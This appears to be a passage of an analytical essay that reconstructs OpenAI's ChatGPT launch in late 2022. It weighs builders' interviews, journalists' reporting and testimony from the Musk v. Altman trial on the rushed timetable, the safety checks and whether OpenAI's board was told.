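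The builders describe three kinds of checking:

- **Evaluations.** OpenAI compared ChatGPT with other models. Schulman said it seemed "a bit more factual and safe" according to "our limited evaluations". He did not name the tests or give scores.
- **Red-teaming.** Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that groups outside the company did the same.
- **Early access.** Trusted users tried the program and gave feedback, and Schulman said OpenAI had beta-tested earlier versions for a few months.

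Schulman's "a bit" is more cautious than the launch post's "substantial reductions", but the two can be reconciled. The post described what RLHF had achieved in general, while Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with models that included InstructGPT, which had already been trained with RLHF. Readers of the post could easily have come away with the stronger impression.

Leike's remark about outside groups matters because OpenAI's published documents from the time describe no outside testing of ChatGPT. Some outside testing probably did take place, since a direct statement from someone involved, made three months after the launch, is stronger evidence than an omission from those documents. Leike did not say who the testers were, how long they had or what they reported. The phrase "everybody at OpenAI" was surely not meant literally.

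Much of the red-teaming seems to have come very late. Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed when Schulman made the final call, but that nobody had yet tested its security vulnerabilities. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining two weeks on this testing. Testers can find a lot in two weeks, but that leaves little time to retrain a model if they find something serious. Turley recalled on OpenAI's podcast that there was always the question of whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model. He was glad the team had not waited, because it got so much feedback from users.

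None of the builders says what would have stopped the launch, but their reasons for going ahead suggest part of the answer. The testers found unwanted outputs, which Agarwal said were acceptable because they were "all things that GPT-3.5 also generates". The team's biggest concern was that the model still made things up, but they released it because it seemed to do so slightly less than its predecessors. These explanations imply that a new kind of harm, or worse factual accuracy than InstructGPT's, would have been a reason to stop. Nobody mentions a fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of false or harmful answers.

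A relative standard like this is defensible. If developers can already get nearly the same model, holding back ChatGPT prevents little harm, and releasing a slightly safer version may be an improvement. Schulman said you can't wait until a system is perfect. Leike added that the real safety problems are very hard to anticipate before people are using a system, but that developers should deal in advance with those they can foresee.

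The comparison's weakness is that it covered the two models but not how they were released. ChatGPT was going to a less expert public, and a fault that developers tend to expect can do more damage among people who believe what they read. Agarwal came close to saying this when she told Heaven that issues the team already knew about had "become critical" because of ChatGPT's popularity.

The builders could have justified a light review by saying they expected only tens of thousands of users. That would have been a fair reason if OpenAI had also limited the number of users, but it had no waitlist. Rachitsky's episode notes in *Inside ChatGPT* list the lack of a waitlist among the "accidental decisions that changed history". Turley said the team had not appreciated how much it mattered to make the program free. If these recollections are right, OpenAI checked the model against its predecessors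 but gave little thought to how many people would use it.

No one in these interviews mentions the Deployment Safety Board, a written sign-off or the nonprofit's board. That is weak evidence that none of them was involved, because the interviewers mostly asked about the technology and its surprising success. Morikawa told Gergely in detail how the ChatGPT team worked and why it shipped so quickly, but he was describing an engineering culture and had no particular reason to list approvals. Schulman comes closest to describing an approval when he says of the final step that the evaluations looked slightly better, "so we decided to go ahead with the release".

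## Journalists' reconstructions: the timetable, the motive and which staff knew

Journalists gave another account of the launch, based mostly on employees who spoke anonymously. It includes a sudden order, colleagues who missed the launch and a worry about rivals, all of which the builders barely mention in their interviews. Most of this account comes from three works. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote about the launch in The New York Times on 3 February 2023. Khaleej Times also ran his column, under the title *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic that November, two days after the board dismissed Altman. Hao returned to the launch in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

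Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), also relies on insiders, but the excerpt that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises is about Altman's dismissal, not ChatGPT's launch.

### Two weeks in November

OpenAI spent 2022 working towards GPT-4. It planned to release the model in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out, according to three people who Roose said knew the company's inner workings. In mid-November, an executive announced that OpenAI would instead release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. This confused some employees, since GPT-4 was nearly ready and far better. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the announcement, which was therefore made on about 17 November.

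Other accounts help date the decision behind that order. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC in December 2023 that the executive team had spent an entire meeting discussing whether to release ChatGPT, according to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. A later Times article, cited by Business Insider, dated Altman's approval to about two weeks before the launch. The Verge (2024) gave almost the same date for Schulman's final decision.

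| Step | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Executives debate whether to release a chatbot | "Weeks before" the launch | OODA Loop, from Lightcap |
| Altman approves the launch | About 16 November | Business Insider, from the Times |
| Schulman makes the final call | About 16 November | The Verge |
| An executive gives staff two weeks | About 17 November | Khaleej Times, from Roose |
| ChatGPT goes online | 30 November | OpenAI |

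The dates are approximate, but they agree well given that different reporters collected the recollections over almost two years. Turley's promise to ship in ten days would fall slightly later, on about 20 November. He may have been talking to his own team after the general announcement, or have remembered the period as shorter than it was.

Later statements by Altman and Turley also support Roose's sources. In early 2023 the sources told him that ChatGPT's working name was "Chat with GPT-3.5", and both men confirmed this under their own names in 2025. Altman has also confirmed that OpenAI originally meant to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. The sources were therefore close enough to the launch to get checkable details right, which makes the rest of their account more believable but doesn't prove it.

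Staff had two weeks to release a chatbot that already existed. Roose wrote that executives decided to "dust off and update" an unreleased bot, and Morikawa told Gergely that the product team had started work that summer. Because Thanksgiving fell in the middle, an office keeping normal hours would have had only about six full working days between the order and the launch.

### A "low-key research preview"

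Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff to treat the release as a "low-key research preview", not a product launch. Brockman used the same phrase speaking to Stratechery in 2026. The phrase became a joke inside the company almost immediately, and employees had it printed on laptop stickers, according to the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quoted.

OpenAI later relied on the same idea in its defence against the Italian regulator, when it was trying to avoid a fine. Hao and Warzel's sources had no such motive, and some of them were critical of the company. Their account makes it very likely that OpenAI was using the label internally in November 2022.

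The purpose of the "research preview" label is less clear. Agarwal told Heaven that staff saw the release partly as an attempt to fix the technology's flaws with the public's feedback. Fedus said they didn't want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". These are reasons for modest publicity. But such a label also affects how much employees prepare, because a company would normally expect a research preview to need less customer support, abuse monitoring and legal work than a consumer product. Nobody has reported an executive giving that as a reason, though OpenAI did end up doing less of this preparation.

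### The rumour about Anthropic

Roose's sources gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. Roose did not name the rivals.

Hao and Warzel reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI about a chatbot at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that Anthropic was rumoured to be releasing its chatbot soon. This was enough, she wrote, to make OpenAI's executives stop waiting for GPT-4 and set the two-week deadline. She also wrote that Anthropic was not actually planning an imminent release.

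Anthropic's public statements support Hao's account that the company had a chatbot. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, Toner, the OpenAI director, wrote that Anthropic had delayed Claude's release until another company put out a similarly capable product, to avoid adding to the hype about AI.

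Anthropic had good reason to present itself as the more careful company, so its explanation needs independent support. The best support is its release of Claude to customers in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If Anthropic had been days or weeks from a launch in November, it would have had little reason to wait that long once OpenAI had gone first. It might have held Claude back to improve it after seeing ChatGPT's success, but the simpler explanation is that no launch was near.

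So the rumour was probably right that Anthropic had a working chatbot but wrong about when it would appear. The rumour could still have driven OpenAI's decision, since executives can act on a false belief. If it did, OpenAI hurried to beat a competitor that was waiting for someone else to go first. None of the published accounts mentions anyone at OpenAI trying to check the rumour, though that would have been hard to do.

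### How good the evidence for the motive is

Roose's account of the fear of rivals cites three people with knowledge of the company. Hao and Warzel's account of the order to launch within weeks cites three people who were at OpenAI. Hendrix (2023) noted in *The Saga at OpenAI* that Hao and Warzel interviewed ten current and former employees for the whole article. Both groups of three are anonymous and could be the same people, so the two reports can't be counted as six witnesses. The more specific claim, that a rumour of an imminent Anthropic release triggered the decision, depends largely on Hao's reporting.

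OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this account when Roose asked. Its spokesman, Niko Felix, declined to comment, and the company refused to make employees available for interviews, according to the fuller copy of Roose's column that Picciano (2023) posted on a university blog in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* But OpenAI was not avoiding the press in general, since *Fortune* had published Kahn's profile, which included interviews with Brockman and Murati, nine days earlier.

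The Atlantic article has a different problem, which is that it appeared during the fight over Altman's dismissal, when employees on both sides had reasons to present the company's history in a particular way. Hao told Hendrix that there had been many leaks and that it was "really unclear who is driving the narratives" in the press. She was talking about the dismissal, but the same caution applies to what people said that week about the launch. Roose's column is safer in this respect because he wrote it nine months before the dispute.

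The builders who have spoken on the record give other motives, such as learning from users and testing the serving systems before GPT-4. Lightcap recalled that Altman strongly favoured "just trying it", because he thought there was something important and personal about communicating with the models in text. None of them mentions Anthropic in these interviews, which is unsurprising because wanting to learn from users is a better public explanation than reacting to a rumour.

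The motives are compatible. Roose's anonymous sources mentioned feedback as well as rivals, so even the less flattering account includes OpenAI's public explanation. The desire to learn from users explains why OpenAI would release a chatbot, but fear of a competitor better explains why executives dropped a plan for early 2023 and gave their staff two weeks.

The timing has one other good explanation. According to the *Forbes* article that Willison quoted, OpenAI revived the chatbot in November because the alternatives had failed to catch on inside the company. Turley's wish to launch before the holidays would then explain the short deadline. It seems likely that competition affected the date, but much less certain that it was the main reason for the release. Roose wrote that "some" executives were worried, and he did not report whether Altman was one of them.

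### Who took part and who missed the launch

Lightcap gave the clearest evidence of consultation. He said the executives were unsure whether releasing the tool was "the right thing to do" or worth their time. He remembered the meeting because Altman usually moves quickly from one topic to the next. His account is stronger evidence than any of the anonymous ones because he spoke under his own name about a meeting of a team he belonged to, but he was speaking a year later, just after Altman's return as chief executive.

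The doubts Lightcap described were mostly about business. OpenAI had a limited number of the specialised chips that run its models, and it saw itself as a company that made tools for developers. "The right thing to do" could also refer to safety, but he gave no example of a safety objection.

Ordinary employees seem to have learned of the decision after executives had made it. Roose called it an "unexpected assignment". Hao and Warzel reported that a few employees were uneasy about rushing out a chatbot when preparations for GPT-4 had already stretched the company. Others expected few problems because OpenAI had already tested GPT-3.5. Agarwal and Schulman said the same in public. Nobody has described a process through which these employees could have changed the outcome.

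Hao and Warzel reported in the Atlantic that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not even realise the launch had happened. This claim is about safety staff who were not working on ChatGPT, and does not mean that OpenAI told none of its safety staff. Leike, who led the alignment team, knew about the tests, and Agarwal, who worked on policy, discussed the model's risks in detail. Hao and Warzel did not say how many safety staff were unaware of the launch or what their jobs were.

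An employee might have heard in mid-November that a chatbot was coming and still not noticed the launch, especially if they had been told it was a minor release. Other evidence suggests that the plan was not secret within the company. Employees guessed at user numbers in a company Slack poll, and Brockman gave staff his own modest forecast the day before the launch.

Even so, the claim suggests that the people who built ChatGPT consulted the safety staff they were already working with, and that other safety staff could be unaware of the launch. At a company with a formal release procedure, the people responsible for safety would normally know the date, because some of them would have to approve the release or be ready to respond to problems.

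Roose also reported that OpenAI's executives had earlier disagreed about safeguards. The company had blocked certain words and phrases in DALL·E 2 and adjusted the system to reduce bias, for instance by including women when a user asked for a picture of a chief executive. Three people told him that some executives, including Altman, found these measures heavy-handed and paternalistic. Altman has said that users should be able to choose a stricter or looser chatbot. OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss sensitive subjects such as politics, sex and religion.

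### A hundred thousand or a million

Hao and Warzel's only source for the staff betting pool was one employee, who said the highest guess was 100,000 users in the first week. Sign-ups passed a million within five days. Some people may have signed up without using the program, but far too few to make that guess correct.

The exact maximum is doubtful, since someone in the Slack poll that The Verge described suggested a million. But that poll and Brockman's forecast both support the main point, that almost nobody expected a number close to the real one. Roose also reported that expectations were low partly because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier.

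In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users. Altman asked him to delete the tweet because advertising such rapid growth was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange. Two people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that he feared too much hype would provoke regulators or raise unrealistic expectations for later models. By early February 2023, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to two unnamed people.

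The low forecast makes the "research preview" label more credible. But OpenAI had no waitlist, so demand that was ten times the forecast, and soon hundreds of times, immediately affected its systems and staff.

### The strain on systems and staff

Brockman told Stratechery that "every single system you can imagine breaking, broke". ChatGPT was running on inefficient low-level code, so a group of engineers spent part of the first weeks switching it to faster versions that OpenAI's researchers already had. Roose reported that two months after the launch, the service had frequent outages because it kept running out of processing power.

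ChatGPT was also expensive to run. Altman wrote on Twitter that an average conversation cost "single-digit cents", which Roose estimated would add up to millions of dollars a week. If each of the five million daily visits was one conversation, the weekly bill would be about $350,000 to $3.2 million, so Roose's estimate holds only towards the top of that range. OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February.

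OpenAI took some of the extra computing power it needed to keep up with demand from its own research groups, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, a summary of the Atlantic article. This strengthened the employees who wanted to commercialise faster and annoyed those more concerned about safety. The executives had discussed the chip shortage before the launch, if Lightcap's recollection is right, but they had expected a much smaller service.

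Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI also had trouble seeing in detail how people were using ChatGPT. It had brought in a traffic-monitoring tool only a few months before and was still developing it. The tool repeatedly failed as ChatGPT grew, and even when it worked, it didn't give employees the detail they needed. They also struggled to build a way to automatically ban repeat abusers. Roose reported that users had found ways around some of the safety features.

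OpenAI's tool for monitoring misuse was unfinished both before and after the launch, which weakens the argument that releasing ChatGPT early was a way to learn from the public. OpenAI received a great deal of feedback, and ChatGPT's builders say it was very useful, but a company can't learn much about misuse it can't see. Nobody has reported whether executives asked the employees responsible for the tool if they were ready. This would be useful to know, because those employees were the best placed to say how a larger audience would affect OpenAI's defences.

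The Atlantic article also describes strain on OpenAI's trust and safety team, which deals with abuse of the company's services. The team was "already small", and OpenAI moved some of its members from other kinds of abuse to a single urgent problem, according to extracts posted by sculd, a forum user. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. The urgent problem was fraud on the API in spring 2023, when people opened accounts in bulk to collect free credit. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4 and an API for ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT launch was only one source of pressure on the team, though people sometimes cite the strain as its direct result. The company's decision to keep releasing products while it was short of staff also contributed.

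Hao traces the crisis that followed to this period. She told Hendrix that OpenAI already had one group that was excited about products and another that feared the technology, and that ChatGPT drove them apart. The first group saw proof that the technology could sell, while the second saw large numbers of people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that he saw no direct causal link between ChatGPT's success and the events of November 2023, which he blamed mainly on personal tensions that the company had failed to deal with.

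## Statements and sworn testimony: what the board knew

ChatGPT's builders and the journalists who covered the launch described who argued for it but said little about the outside directors. Helen Toner said publicly, eighteen months after the launch, that nobody had told them about it, and she later repeated this under oath. Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis have given similar testimony, and Altman has acknowledged that he probably did not email the board about the release. The lack of formal notice is therefore one of the better-established facts about the launch, but it is much less clear how much the directors already knew about OpenAI's plans for a chatbot.

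### Toner's interview and Taylor's reply

On an episode of The TED AI Show podcast released on 28 May 2024, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, as Fortune (2024) reported. As her first example, she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) described the interview as her fullest account yet of why she and other directors had dismissed Altman. At the time, in November 2023, they had said only that he was not "consistently candid" with them, as Silicon UK noted.

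Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's return, replied that he was disappointed to see Toner still revisiting these issues. He said a review of Altman's dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the earlier board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between that board and Altman.

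None of this contradicts what Toner said about ChatGPT. She offered the launch as an example of Altman's lack of candour, and directors who felt their chief executive was keeping things from them would naturally lose trust in him. Taylor came closer to answering her that week in The Economist, where he and another director, Larry Summers, responded to an essay by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman might not have thought such a release worth reporting to the board, and Taylor and Summers did not write that he had reported it.

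The WilmerHale review might have established exactly what each director knew, but OpenAI published only a summary, which does not mention the launch. The trial did not reveal more. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, asked the judge to exclude the review, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) mostly granted his request. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently, because the jury would then have needed a "mini-trial" on the investigation.

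### The lawsuit and its records

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He first sued in February 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. His lawyers cited the ChatGPT launch in arguing that OpenAI's managers had hidden important decisions from the nonprofit's board.

Lawyers deposed most of the main figures in 2025, and the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in early 2026. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces parts of the depositions word for word. These extracts are the best evidence of what the witnesses said, but they are incomplete, and GeekWire pointed out that the exhibits were a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

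The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provided live audio from 4 May (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026), but most published quotations come from reporters who were writing as they listened. Their versions of the same sentence often differ, sometimes in ways that matter.

### Helen Toner

Toner had been on the board for about a year when ChatGPT came out. In a video deposition played to the jury on 6 May, she testified that she had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter. GeekWire reported that this didn't surprise her, but that she thought it showed OpenAI's processes were "inadequate" for decisions with a "material impact on the mission". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's log of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), reports that she also said the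 episode made her believe Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Toner's best-known remark exists in two versions. In The Verge's log, she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Local News Matters (2026), a Bay Area news site, left out "very". The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) has an ellipsis where "very" would go, so Toner almost certainly said the word. The shorter version suggests that Altman told the board nothing. The full version is a complaint about how much he told it, and is easier to reconcile with his claim that the directors had discussed a chat product.

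Reports also differ on how she first heard about the release. According to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. This account and the one about the screenshots could both be true if the other director contacted her that day. But the reporter may have confused two events. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, has described a very similar scene in which an employee stopped a director after a board meeting and asked about a test of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft had run that test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

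Local News Matters seems to have confused the same two events. It reported that Toner was concerned about the release of "ChatGPT-4" because the board "did not know about it beforehand", then immediately described a version that Microsoft had released without the DSB's approval. OpenAI has never had a product called ChatGPT-4. The quoted words could refer to ChatGPT or to the test in India, but they are unlikely to refer to GPT-4 itself, since Toner testified that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in summer 2022. Toner probably talked about the launch and the India test one after the other, so someone listening in court could easily have confused them.

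The version involving the screenshots is better supported. Toner mentioned Twitter on the podcast in 2024, two years before the trial, and GeekWire found the screenshots in the deposition filings before any reporter heard the video in court. In both versions, she learned of ChatGPT from someone other than Altman.

### Tasha McCauley

McCauley, like Toner, testified that she had no notice and learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on social media. She called it "extremely concerning" that a "major release" could happen without the board's knowledge, according to GeekWire.

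In her deposition, McCauley also connected the launch to Altman's dismissal a year later. In the passage that Heath printed, a lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents contributed to the decision to dismiss him. One was "Mr. Altman's failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", and she answered "Yes." The others were delays in adding an AI safety expert to the board, a dispute over Toner's seat, and three matters involving safety reviews of GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo.

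This shows that McCauley counted the launch among her reasons, but not how much it mattered to her. The lawyer supplied the wording and she only agreed to it. Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour, not on any single incident. Altman told the jury that when the directors dismissed him, they said only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in a later part of The Verge's log). If his account is right, nobody raised ChatGPT with him on the day, and the evidence that it contributed to the dismissal comes from what directors said afterwards.

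Toner and McCauley are not fully independent witnesses. They voted together to dismiss Altman, lost their seats when he returned, and wrote The Economist essay together. Both have an interest in showing that they had good reasons to dismiss him. But that interest is more likely to lead them to overstate how serious the episode was than to invent it, and Altman has not disputed that it happened.

McCauley discussed the launch again before the jury, according to the *TechCrunch* report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The report describes her concern that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work.

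### Shivon Zilis

Zilis went further than the other two. According to Robertson and colleagues, she told the jury on 6 May that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She said this was the first concern about Altman that she had raised internally. Business Insider reported much the same testimony without the word "extreme", writing that the entire board "raised concern" about the release happening "without any board communication".

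A third report, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, could mislead readers about when the directors objected. It presented her words as a hint of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release. But she complained that the board didn't know about the launch in advance, so her words make more sense as a description of what directors said afterwards.

"The entire board" can refer to at most the six outside directors, since the other three directors were running OpenAI. Three of the six, D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd, do not appear in press accounts of testimony about the launch, so Zilis is the only source for how those three directors reacted.

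Her ties to Musk make this a problem. The Verge (2026) reported that she began working for him in 2017 and described her job to the court as covering his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". They have four children. The first two, twins, were born in 2021 while she was on OpenAI's board, and she did not tell the other directors that Musk was the father until July 2022, when a news outlet was about to reveal it. The board then let her stay. Altman testified that this was "a close call for me personally", but that he valued her advice and hoped keeping her would help maintain friendly relations with Musk.

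California Insider reported that OpenAI's lawyers presented Zilis as Musk's ally inside the company. In 2018 she had asked Musk whether he wanted her to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She denied that passing information to him was part of her job while she was a director. The judge had already ruled that her relationship with Musk was "highly relevant to Zilis's credibility". Her answers on the stand sometimes differed from those in her deposition. Musk's lawyers were also representing her.

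Some of her conduct suggests that she was not trying to damage Altman. She texted him her support when the board dismissed him in November 2023. She had also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in early 2023, soon after the launch that she says caused extreme concern. She could have approved the investment while still angry about the launch, but her vote suggests that her anger was limited.

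Toner, McCauley and Altman all support Zilis on the basic question of whether the board had notice of the launch, so her credibility matters mostly for the claim that the board protested. If the directors did complain as a group in December 2022 or soon after, Altman knew about the problem almost a year before they dismissed him, and the complaint was not an excuse they thought of later. Board minutes or emails from those weeks could confirm this. OpenAI's lawyers cross-examined Zilis at length, but the main points that Local News Matters lists are about Musk, Tesla, the nonprofit structure and Microsoft, not the launch. This suggests that the lawyers saw little to gain by contesting her account of it.

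### Altman's answer

Altman's fullest known answer comes from one of the court filings, which GeekWire summarised. He described the release as a "research preview" built on technology OpenAI already had. He said the directors "had been talking for months" about a chat product, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed them about this release. GeekWire quoted only a few words of the answer, so how he qualified it is uncertain.

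The claim that the board had discussed a chat product is believable. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in summer 2022, and Toner thought D'Angelo took his duties more seriously afterwards because the technology was advancing so fast. The company was also planning to release a chatbot with GPT-4 in early 2023, and it would be odd if nobody had mentioned this to the board. Neither Toner nor McCauley denies the claim in press accounts of their testimony.

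But the directors could not have learned of the actual launch from those discussions, because OpenAI's executives dropped the plan to wait for GPT-4 only in mid-November, about two weeks before the release. A director who had followed every earlier conversation would still have expected a different model, several months later. Everyone could therefore be telling the truth. The board probably knew that OpenAI was working towards a chatbot, but at least three of its members did not know that one was about to come out.

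Altman's "probably" is a substantial admission, even though it sounds evasive. An email to the directors would have been the easiest way for OpenAI to discredit three hostile witnesses. Its lawyers had every reason to look for one, but they evidently had none to show. Altman's answer, as GeekWire reports it, does not rule out a phone call or a passing remark to one director, which would have left less of a trace, but he does not seem to have claimed that either happened.

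Altman told the jury that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, according to Lopatto and Field. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and when Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied "I do not think so", DW reported. The reports of his testimony mainly cover his honesty in general, his dealings with Musk and his dismissal, and add nothing to his earlier answer about ChatGPT.

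If OpenAI's executives were hurrying to get ahead of competitors, they might also have hesitated to tell directors with ties to those competitors about the launch. Zilis had close links to Musk. Reid Hoffman, another director, had co-founded a rival AI company called Inflection. In October 2022, in messages that Heath printed, Sutskever wrote that he felt "betrayed" by this, while Altman defended Hoffman as "generally a good board member". Altman has never given directors' ties to competitors as a reason, though. His own explanation is that he thought he was releasing a small demonstration of technology that OpenAI already had.

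### The other executives

Sutskever, Brockman and Murati were senior enough in November 2022 to know whether anyone had spoken to the directors about the launch. None of them answers that question in the press accounts of their testimony.

Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 dealt at length with the 52-page memo about Altman that he sent to the independent directors before the dismissal. He also said that he had not interacted with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. If 2022 was similar, directors had few chances to hear about a project informally, especially one that went from decision to release in two weeks.

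Sutskever also said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" because parts of his memo relied on what Murati had told him. The same caution applies to the launch, since Toner, McCauley and Zilis know first-hand that Altman did not tell them about it but can know only second-hand whether he told anyone else.

In an exchange from 2022 in the unsealed messages, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not doing enough to "hurt" Stability AI, a company that published its models for anyone to use. Murati agreed that OpenAI should offer its technology to more developers, but she objected to getting something out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" just because they had heard that Stability was about to release a similar model. The exchange is not about ChatGPT, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders had discussed rushing out a release because of a rumour about a rival, which is what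 Hao says happened with ChatGPT.

At trial, Murati criticised Altman's management, testifying that he told different people different things. She said her issue with him was "about Sam creating chaos" and not about safety. Her testimony gives some support to the directors' general complaint about his candour, but not to any particular claim about the launch.

There is even less from Brockman. In October 2022 he told Altman and Sutskever that he would "demo dv3" to Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, and ask whether he wanted to buy OpenAI shares. "Dv3" was very probably text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI announced in the same week as ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently showed unreleased models to selected outsiders as a normal practice, so secrecy alone would not explain why the outside directors heard nothing.

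### Microsoft's money and what Microsoft knew

The exhibits contain more about Microsoft's commercial pressure on OpenAI than about Microsoft's part in the launch. According to Murati's notes from the time, the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the same. This is good evidence of what Altman told his staff but weaker evidence of what Microsoft demanded, because Murati heard it from Altman, who may have wanted to motivate people.

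The target doesn't explain the launch very well. OpenAI responded to it by hiring more salespeople and building up its business with large companies. ChatGPT was free, expensive to run, and released a month before the end of 2022, so it could hardly have helped with that year's revenue. The larger investment, which OpenAI and Microsoft had been negotiating since the summer, is a more plausible influence, because a popular product could only strengthen OpenAI's position. But none of the published exhibits shows an executive making that argument for releasing ChatGPT, and OpenAI's staff did not expect it to be popular.

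One exhibit, a draft chapter from *An Inflection Point*, could be read as evidence that Microsoft knew about ChatGPT months in advance. Nadella was writing the book with Marco Iansiti in 2023. The draft says that at a dinner at Bill Gates's home on 24 August 2022, Altman gave Nadella, Scott and several researchers a "hush-hush demo" of a "forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4".

Nobody at the dinner can have used the name ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose it only just before the launch. The draft's wording must come from 2023, when the name was well known. Altman demonstrated GPT-4, perhaps with a chat interface. Microsoft's leaders had therefore seen the stronger model by August and may have known that OpenAI wanted to build an assistant with it, which is about as much as OpenAI's own directors knew after their demonstration that summer. The dinner can't show that Microsoft knew about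 the 30 November launch, because OpenAI didn't decide on it until almost three months later.

GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents but did not report whether Microsoft knew about the launch in advance. Someone there probably did, because OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, the 2021 investment deal let Microsoft place up to ten of its employees at OpenAI. Even if a Microsoft engineer knew, that would not mean Nadella was consulted, and there is no published record of either.

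Microsoft's lawyers portrayed the company to the jury as a bystander. They asked witness after witness some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?", as Robertson and colleagues noted. The judge had found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft might have had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Her finding concerned the alleged breach of OpenAI's duties to its donors, so it has no bearing on whether Microsoft knew about ChatGPT.

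In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month and said the only real reason to hurry was that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity". Nadella replied that sooner was best. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers there were. Altman said that legal issues had delayed the subscription, that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The subscription began on 1 February, about a week after Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment.

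These messages show that Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, took a close interest in a product that was already a success, but not that it had asked for the product or influenced its release date.

### How the case ended

The jury's verdict on 18 May 2026 did not resolve any of this. After a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that they answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

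No court has ruled on whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT, or on whether Toner, McCauley and Zilis were believable. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled in Musk's favour by refusing OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial, but it decided only that a jury should hear the evidence.

A verdict on the merits might not have helped much to establish what the board knew about the launch. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. Jurors could have decided those claims either way, whether or not they believed the directors' testimony about the launch.

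The next day, Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. He would first have to address the deadline, and another jury could hear the directors' testimony only in a new trial.

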